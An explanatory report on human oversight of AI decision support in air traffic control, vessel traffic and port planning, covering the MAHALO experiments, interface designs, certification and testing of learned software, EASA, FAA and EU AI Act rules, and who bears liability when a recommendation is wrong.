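MAHALO, a European research project, tested matching and explanation together. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they returned to supervise an agent that handled routine traffic and recommended turns to resolve conflicts.

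The recommendations came from a model of the individual controller, a model of the whole group, or an optimiser that ignored controllers' preferences. The display showed the recommended heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the heading with both the diagram and a written explanation. Each controller saw all nine combinations in two conflicts, one with paths crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees.

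| Simulation | Advice with the highest agreement ratings |
|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised |
| Italy, 134 degrees | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group |

Personal advice did well in Sweden but not in Italy. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own way of working than the advice meant to be personal. The researchers had too little data to train reliable personal models, so they built the models from patterns in each controller's earlier decisions. But most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. The poor result in Italy may therefore be due more to the models than to personal advice itself.

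The optimisers also differed between the countries. The Italian one acted early and targeted a distance of about 7 miles between the aircraft, while the Swedish one acted later and targeted about 10.5 miles. Both distances exceed the 5-mile minimum. Controllers responded better when the distance was close to the one they usually left between aircraft.

More explanation did not increase acceptance or agreement overall and, if anything, tended to reduce them. The diagram and text made it easier to see what distance the software was aiming for. Controllers who preferred a similar distance usually responded at least as well with more explanation. The others understood the recommendation better but disliked it, so they tended to agree less and make bigger changes to the advice.

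This result is useful, but it concerns preferences. MAHALO did not test deliberately wrong advice, so when a controller changed a 10.5-mile gap to 8 miles, neither gap was an error. An experiment on judgement would also have included a recommendation that left only 4 miles, and measured whether the explanation helped controllers notice the error.

In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) turned the project's findings into 20 design guidelines and concluded that controllers don't need an explanation as long as the system is doing the right thing. But a controller can't know that without checking, and the system may be most convincing when it makes a familiar mistake. The controllers were reluctant to base decisions on the software's output without inspecting it first, according to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*.

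### Leaving more of the solution to the person

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for pilots, argues that many tools cause problems because they give a finished recommendation without supporting the rest of the decision process. Tools that offer options, criticise a proposal or show the limits of safe action leave more of that process to the person.

#### Several options

A list of options gives people something to compare, but the options may all depend on the same mistaken assumption. In the berth example, software could offer a planner three plans that all assume ship B will arrive at hour 1. If B is six hours late, comparing those plans may not have helped. The software would be more useful if it showed the best plan if B is on time, the best plan if B is late, and the arrival time at which the choice changes. The planner would then know to check B's arrival time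 with the ship's agent before deciding.

#### Proposing first

With a critiquing system, the person proposes a solution and the software looks for problems with it. This should reduce the influence of an early recommendation, because the person has already studied the situation. UK controllers have a limited form of this kind of system when they test an instruction in iFACTS or iTEC.

A critic can still push people towards a bad decision. In the third case of Layton and colleagues' experiment with airline pilots, the software favoured the gap between two storms. A critic based on the same software might have criticised the safer western route for its turbulence, and a pilot who had found that route independently could then have abandoned it. A critic also has no proposal to assess when a controller hasn't noticed a conflict, so the software would still need to give warnings.

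Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do, which saves time but may influence how the controller sees the problem. Criticism comes after the decision, when changing the plan takes more time. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) used a simplified air traffic task to study an approach between the two, in which the controller's own decisions determine when help appears. None of these studies seems to have compared advice and criticism when both are sometimes wrong.

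#### The limits of safe action

The Solution Space Diagram, used in MAHALO and in Westin's experiments, shows which headings or speeds would lead to a conflict. In one version, a ring around the selected aircraft is red where a heading would cause a loss of separation within two minutes, and yellow where it would in two to five minutes. The controller can choose any heading in the clear part of the ring.

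In the earlier example, aircraft A and B lose separation if B flies at 460 knots. The diagram would mark A's headings from about 1 degree right of its current course to 20 degrees left as unsafe. The controller can see at once that a small right turn would keep the aircraft separated, while a left turn would have to be large. A recommendation to turn left by 10 degrees would be easy to reject because it falls in the middle of the unsafe band.

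The diagram depends on the same forecast as a recommendation. If B actually flies at 440 knots, the unsafe band extends to about 3 degrees right, so a controller who turned A right by 2 degrees would have chosen an unsafe heading that looked safe on the diagram. Designers could add a margin to the band, but this would also rule out some safe headings.

There is little evidence on how much the diagram improves decisions. Controllers had it in every condition of Westin's main experiment, so that experiment can't show what the diagram adds to an ordinary radar display. In the follow-up, the nine trainees compared the ring with a fuller version that showed all possible speeds at once. They found the fuller version more cluttered but easier to understand, and it made no difference to how much advice they accepted. All the advice was workable, so this result doesn't count against the fuller version.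 A test with unsafe advice would be more informative, because the diagram lets a controller check a recommendation without trusting the software's reasons.

### What the guidance tells designers

The FAA paid for a three-year effort to turn such research into advice for its own developers. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) covers software that raises alerts, helps diagnose faults or recommends plans in air traffic control, flow management and maintenance. Philip Smith, the lead author, also worked on the 1994 experiment with airline pilots.

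The FAA's project description, *Human Factors Guidance for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of AI/ML*, asks for specific guidance on people's roles and responsibilities, the software's functions and interface, and how to evaluate the result. For SMART, defining roles would mean stating whether a controller can refuse a route change that a manager has accepted. Evaluating it properly would mean giving managers some plans based on a bad forecast and counting how many they reject. The FAA doesn't appear to have published a test of SMART, or of any other working tool, against the guidance.

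Kirwan's 165 requirements, from the European HAIKU project, also cover the organisation around the software. They fall into eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* places them second in a six-step process. Designers first analyse the task, then apply the requirements, look systematically for what could go wrong, run simulations with people, test training and readiness, and keep monitoring the system in use.

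This process has some practical consequences:

- Designers should fit the explanation to the job. A startled pilot needs to know which instrument to look at, while a crew choosing a new airport has time to compare fuel, runway length and passengers' connections.
- They should check whether the software is gradually changing the person's role. A remote tower assistant that acts unless the controller vetoes it could turn the controller into a spectator.
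- They should plan for more training than usual, including on how to recognise when the software is out of its depth.

HAIKU's researchers applied the requirements to two cockpit prototypes and one for a control tower. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the design teams found the approach acceptable, and it worked for prototypes at different stages of development. To test whether the requirements also lead to better decisions, researchers could build one version of the diversion assistant that meets them and one that doesn't, then compare how many crews using each version accept an airport whose runway is too short.

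## Who approves these systems, and who answers when they err?

Design guidance is optional, but developers must satisfy a regulator when they need its approval. In Europe, they need approval for software that helps controllers keep aircraft apart, but not for software that plans berths. Aviation regulators are still writing rules for learned models because their usual methods depend on tracing every part of a program to a requirement.

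### Why learned software is hard to approve

Engineers normally start with a requirement for the whole system, such as warning the controller of a conflict at least two minutes ahead. They break it down into requirements for each part, write code to meet them and test the code against them. An assessor can then trace any line of code to the requirement it serves.

A neural network breaks this chain. Its behaviour comes from thousands or more numerical weights set during training, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, concludes that existing guidance for software and complex hardware is inadequate for such systems. Engineers also usually list the ways each part could fail, but may be unable to do so for a trained network.

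The problem affects only part of the software. After training, the network is a mathematical function, and programmers can use ordinary methods to check that the computer calculates it correctly. Showing that the function is the right one is harder. The FAA and NASA are exploring an approach in which developers argue that they have defined what the system should do (intent), that it does this (correctness), and that nothing else it does causes unacceptable harm (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge, because a network can pass every test and still behave strangely in an untested situation.

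Assessors therefore have to examine the data as well. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks how developers selected and labelled their data and whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will be used. A route-forecasting system trained on few stormy days might fail this check.

### Thirty million hours without a failure

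Developers could instead run the software and count its dangerous failures, but this takes far too long. If failures occur at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *λ*, testers need a failure-free run long enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

*t* = −ln(0.05) / *λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

For a limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the required test time *t* is about 30 million hours, or some 3,400 years for one installation. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

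Testing at 100 control centres at once would reduce the testing time from 3,400 years to 34. But the developers couldn't change the software during that time, because an update might introduce a new fault. The traffic would also have to stay much the same, or the early years would be poor evidence about the later ones.

The software can be less reliable if a person checks its advice. If controllers reject nine out of ten dangerous recommendations, the software could make one every million hours, and the test would take about 340 years. If they reject only half, the test would take about 1,700 years. The required length of the test therefore depends on how often people accept wrong advice, which nobody seems to have measured in live operations.

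### What developers can do instead

Since no single test is enough, developers combine several kinds of evidence. They can start by limiting the conditions of use, for example to en route sectors with at most 15 aircraft and no thunderstorms. EASA suggests asking applicants what their system should not be used for. Tight limits make testing more manageable, but if a tool switches off when a storm arrives, controllers have to take over when the work is hardest.

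An independent monitor can block unsafe output. Suppose a learned tool makes an unsafe recommendation once in 1,000 hours, and a simpler program checks its output and misses one unsafe recommendation in 10,000. If their errors are independent, an unsafe recommendation reaches the controller once in 10 million hours. Engineers could support the monitor's figure by showing that it catches all of 30,000 unsafe recommendations in a simulator.

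But the two programs may share a source of error. If 1 percent of the unsafe recommendations result from a wrong altitude that the monitor also receives, the monitor will miss them. An unsafe recommendation would then reach the controller about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times more often than if the two programs failed independently.

The FAA asks why designers would use a secondary system only as a backup if it can guarantee correct performance. One answer is that the backup may be safe but inefficient. The Mallard agent, for example, falls back on cautious vertical separation when it finds no better plan, but using that method all the time would keep many aircraft at inefficient levels.

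Simulation can provide the missing hours. A thousand simulators running at ten times normal speed would complete 30 million hours in about four months, but they can reveal only the failures that their designers made possible. In exams such as Machine Basic Training, an instructor can judge how well an agent controls traffic, but three exercises are too few to show how often it fails.

In shadow running, the software receives live data but doesn't influence traffic, as in Heathrow's trial of Aimee. This exposes it to real radar faults and odd pilot behaviour. But 90 days (2,160 hours) without a failure at one site would support only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 720 hours. Shadow running also can't show how controllers would respond to the advice or how traffic would change if they followed it.

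A staged release starts at one site or in the quietest hours and expands if the results are good. It works best if managers decide beforehand what would make them stop, such as a certain number of overloaded sectors. Otherwise they may explain away each problem. The FAA recommends a similar progression across aviation, starting with low-risk uses such as experimental aircraft and small drones.

### Aviation regulators: drafts, a roadmap and principles

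EASA distinguishes four levels of AI by the part that people play:

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Background sorting of old flight data |
| 1 | Assists a person with information or decisions | Maastricht's route forecasts, or a recommended turn |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A remote tower assistant that acts unless the controller vetoes it |
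| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | An agent that controls a sector alone |

The examples are illustrations, not EASA's classifications. Most decision support in use today would be at Level 1, which includes both forecasts and finished recommendations. People respond differently to forecasts than to recommendations, so the level alone is a poor guide to how much user testing a tool needs.

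EASA's rules for AI are still drafts. In November 2025, the agency proposed general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, covering software that assists people or cooperates with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the standards to each part of aviation. EASA intends to amend rules on air traffic management, controller licensing and ground equipment, among others, according to its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

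In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance that extends its earlier work to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (software that reasons with explicit rules). According to EASA (2026), the person using such a system might be remote or not present. The guidance is meant to inform future rules and doesn't permit anyone to run a sector without a controller.

European providers must follow the existing rules until the new ones arrive. EASA certifies new equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart. For flow management equipment, the provider or an approved manufacturer can normally issue a statement of compliance instead. A provider that introduces a new tool must also assess the safety of the change and notify its national authority, which decides whether to review the change.

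The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. A port or airport might train an arrival forecaster on last year's data and then freeze it. Assessors can test that version and each replacement before it goes into service. If the forecaster adjusted itself every night, they would have no fixed version to approve and would have to assess the learning process.

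The FAA gives lower priority to systems that keep learning in use than to learned systems, whose training ends before they enter service. In 2024 it expected research on systems that keep learning to take more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. The FAA has a precedent for learned systems in ACAS X, the newer standard for collision avoidance on aircraft, whose developers used machine learning to build its risk models.

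But the roadmap is mainly about aircraft and explicitly excludes AI that improves the efficient use of airspace, which is SMART's main purpose. The FAA also operates air traffic control, so it approves such tools for its own use, although a separate office within the agency oversees the air traffic organisation. This is one reason lawmakers' unanswered questions about SMART's safety evaluation matter.

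The UK's Civil Aviation Authority has relied more on general principles. Its 2024 strategy applies the government's five AI principles to aviation: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. There doesn't appear to be a separate UK approval for AI in air traffic control, so NATS would have to justify a new tool under the existing rules for changes to its systems. This leaves more room for new techniques but gives developers less idea of what evidence will be enough.

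### How the EU AI Act treats aircraft, ships and cranes

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that the requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission writes rules for AI safety components in several parts of aviation, including air traffic management. A conflict resolution tool therefore doesn't have to meet the requirements directly. EASA's current proposals are meant to turn them into aviation standards.

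The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The deadline for air traffic management depends instead on when the aviation rules are ready.

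One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules seem not to cover vessel traffic services (VTS). The act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic but doesn't mention sea traffic, and EU law on marine equipment covers equipment aboard ships, not on shore. A learned model that controls traffic lights could therefore be high-risk while one that warns a VTS operator of a collision is not.

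Port machinery has a separate approval route. The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves the details to sector law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Manufacturers will have to follow the EU's new machinery regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A camera system that stops a crane when it detects a person might need this assessment. However, manufacturers could argue that a network isn't self-evolving if it stops learning before delivery. The FAA draws the same distinction between learned and learning AI.

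The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), software that only assists users or optimises performance won't automatically count as high-risk if its failure poses no danger to health or safety. This seems reasonable for a berth plan that wastes a few hours, but it would be harder to justify for a yard plan that sends vehicles through an area where mechanics are working.

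A terminal could still face the act's high-risk requirements if it uses software that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. This probably includes a dispatch tool that gives the difficult jobs to drivers with the best past performance, but not one that sends the nearest truck. The supplier of a covered tool would have to meet the requirements from December 2027.

### Where nobody approves the tool

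International rules on vessel traffic services (VTS) largely leave software approval to individual countries. Under the IMO's guidelines, governments should authorise VTS providers and ensure they have suitable equipment and qualified staff. In its guidance on decision support tools for VTS staff, IALA, now formally the International Organization for Marine Aids to Navigation, treats the tools as aids to the operator's judgement. The guidance isn't binding unless a country adopts it, and IALA doesn't certify products.

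The IMO's code for autonomous ships won't fill this gap, because it covers ships and the centres that operate them remotely. A VTS operator may have to deal with such a ship, but the code doesn't require tests of the software the operator uses. Drafts of the code keep a human master responsible for each ship, even if the master is ashore. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in 2032.

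Most terminal planning software receives no official approval. The table shows who checks different tools before they go into service in the EU.

| Tool | Who checks it | How the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended turn for a controller | EASA, and the national authority if it chooses to review the change | Through aviation rules that are still in draft |
| Flow management plan | The provider or an approved manufacturer, and possibly the national authority | Through the same draft rules |
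| Collision warning for a VTS operator | The VTS provider, under national rules | Apparently not at all |
| Learned safety function in a crane | An independent body, if the function counts as self-evolving | Through machinery law |
| Berth plan | The terminal and its supplier | Not at all, in most cases |

Requiring approval for every berth-planning system would be excessive, since most errors waste only time and money. But without approval, the terminal has to test the system itself, and a buyer may not know what to ask. EASA has a sensible rule for tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it should be qualified if staff rely on it in safety-related work without such a check. A terminal could apply the same rule by having someone check any plan that brings people close to moving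 machines.

### One wrong turn

Suppose that, in the earlier example, a European controller accepts a recommendation to turn aircraft A left by 10 degrees, which would bring it within about 0.1 miles of aircraft B. A colleague notices, and the aircraft pass 2 miles apart. Nobody is hurt, but this is still a serious loss of separation.

The controller will probably have to explain the decision and may need retraining. EU incident-reporting rules protect staff from punishment by their employer for honest mistakes, but not for wilful misconduct or gross negligence. The employer must show that it assessed the tool properly and trained its staff to use it. If the tool ignored a correct radar position, the vendor must explain why. The national authority may also have to explain why it accepted the change or chose not to review it.

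According to the FAA, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system designer as automation takes over work. The designer and maintainer are accountable for the AI unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else. This principle is clearest when software acts alone, but when a controller has accepted a recommendation, the vendor can argue that the tool only offered advice.

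If people had died, the employer or the state would probably face claims. In 2006 a German court held Germany liable for the Überlingen collision, even though a Swiss company had been controlling that part of German airspace. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's employees of negligent homicide. By then, a man who had lost his family in the collision had killed the controller who was on duty.

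In the United States, victims generally sue the federal government rather than the individual controller. The government can be liable for a controller's careless instruction, but it is immune from suit over many decisions that involve policy judgement. A court might therefore treat a controller's use of a tool differently from the FAA's decision to buy it.

### One wrong warning and one wrong plan

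Suppose vessel traffic service (VTS) software wrongly predicts that an outbound tanker will stay in its lane and recommends telling an inbound container ship that the way is clear. The operator does so, and the ships collide. Each ship's master remains responsible for navigation, so the owners of damaged cargo would normally claim against the shipowners first. International conventions usually let shipowners limit how much they pay.

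National law determines whether the VTS authority also has to pay. In *Indian Towing* (1955), the US Supreme Court held that the government could be liable for carelessly letting a lighthouse go dark, because mariners relied on the light. A shipowner could make a similar argument about a VTS message, but would have to show that someone was careless and that the master reasonably relied on the message. A claim against the software vendor would be harder because the shipowner has no contract with it.

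Suppose the terminal's software recommends holding a berth for ship B, which arrives six hours late while ship A waits. The main loss is A's time. The contract between the terminal and the shipping line determines whether the terminal owes compensation, and the terminal can recover the money from its software vendor only if the vendor contract allows it. Auckland's port had obtained no guarantees of its software's performance, according to the independent review. The planner may get a reprimand but is unlikely to pay, and the state has no role because it never approved the tool.

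If a wrong plan sends a vehicle into a mechanic, workplace safety authorities would investigate the employer. A new EU directive on product liability also treats software as a product, and lets injured people claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover a shipping company's lost time, so the vendor of the faulty software could be liable to the mechanic but not to the owner of ship A.

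Forecasts that come with probabilities make it harder to define a defect. Innaxis, a research institute that worked on AI assistants for aviation, expects them to require new liability models. Software that gives a wrong forecast with 90 percent confidence may still have worked as intended, since one in ten such forecasts should be wrong. A single accident therefore can't show whether the software was defective, but a log of many forecasts could. If 250 out of 1,000 forecasts at 90 percent confidence were wrong, instead of about 100, the vendor would have trouble defending the 90 percent figure.

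### Blame without control

Some critics argue that keeping a person formally in charge mainly protects the companies that make and buy the software. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

According to IFATCA, a controller who has watched for long periods may no longer be able to contribute meaningfully to a recovery. The controller still has the legal authority to intervene, but that authority is much less useful.

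Workload alone can prevent people from properly checking an AI system's recommendations. If a terminal planner receives 60 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes 90 seconds, checking an hour's recommendations would take 90 minutes, so the planner has to accept some unchecked. Blaming the planner for accepting a bad one would be unfair, because the employer had made it impossible to check them all.

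Someone must be able to stop an operation without first discussing who is responsible. In the near miss at JFK, for example, the controller didn't need anyone's permission to cancel the take-off. The FAA warns that describing software as a copilot or colleague makes responsibility unclear, because software can't be accountable for anything. If a controller and an AI "teammate" shared the final decision, each part of the organisation might assume that another had checked it.

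This is a good argument for giving people clear authority, but it doesn't follow that they should take all the blame. IFATCA wants the human operator to stay in control and also argues that operators, supervisors, designers and politicians share responsibility for how the system performs. Both are possible if the controller makes the decision at the time and investigators later examine everyone who shaped it. But when responsibility is shared, a vendor, an employer and a regulator can each blame the other two, so contracts and safety cases need to state who must test what.

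The person's authority is real only if the employer provides enough time, information and training, and lets staff reject advice without penalty. EASA accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests asking whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. A regulator could require evidence of this before approval, for example by having controllers use the tool at full workload with some wrong recommendations included.

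After an accident, investigators can run a similar test by showing the same screen to ten other qualified controllers, with the same traffic and the same few seconds to respond. If eight of them also accept the recommendation, retraining the controller who was on duty will do little to prevent another accident.
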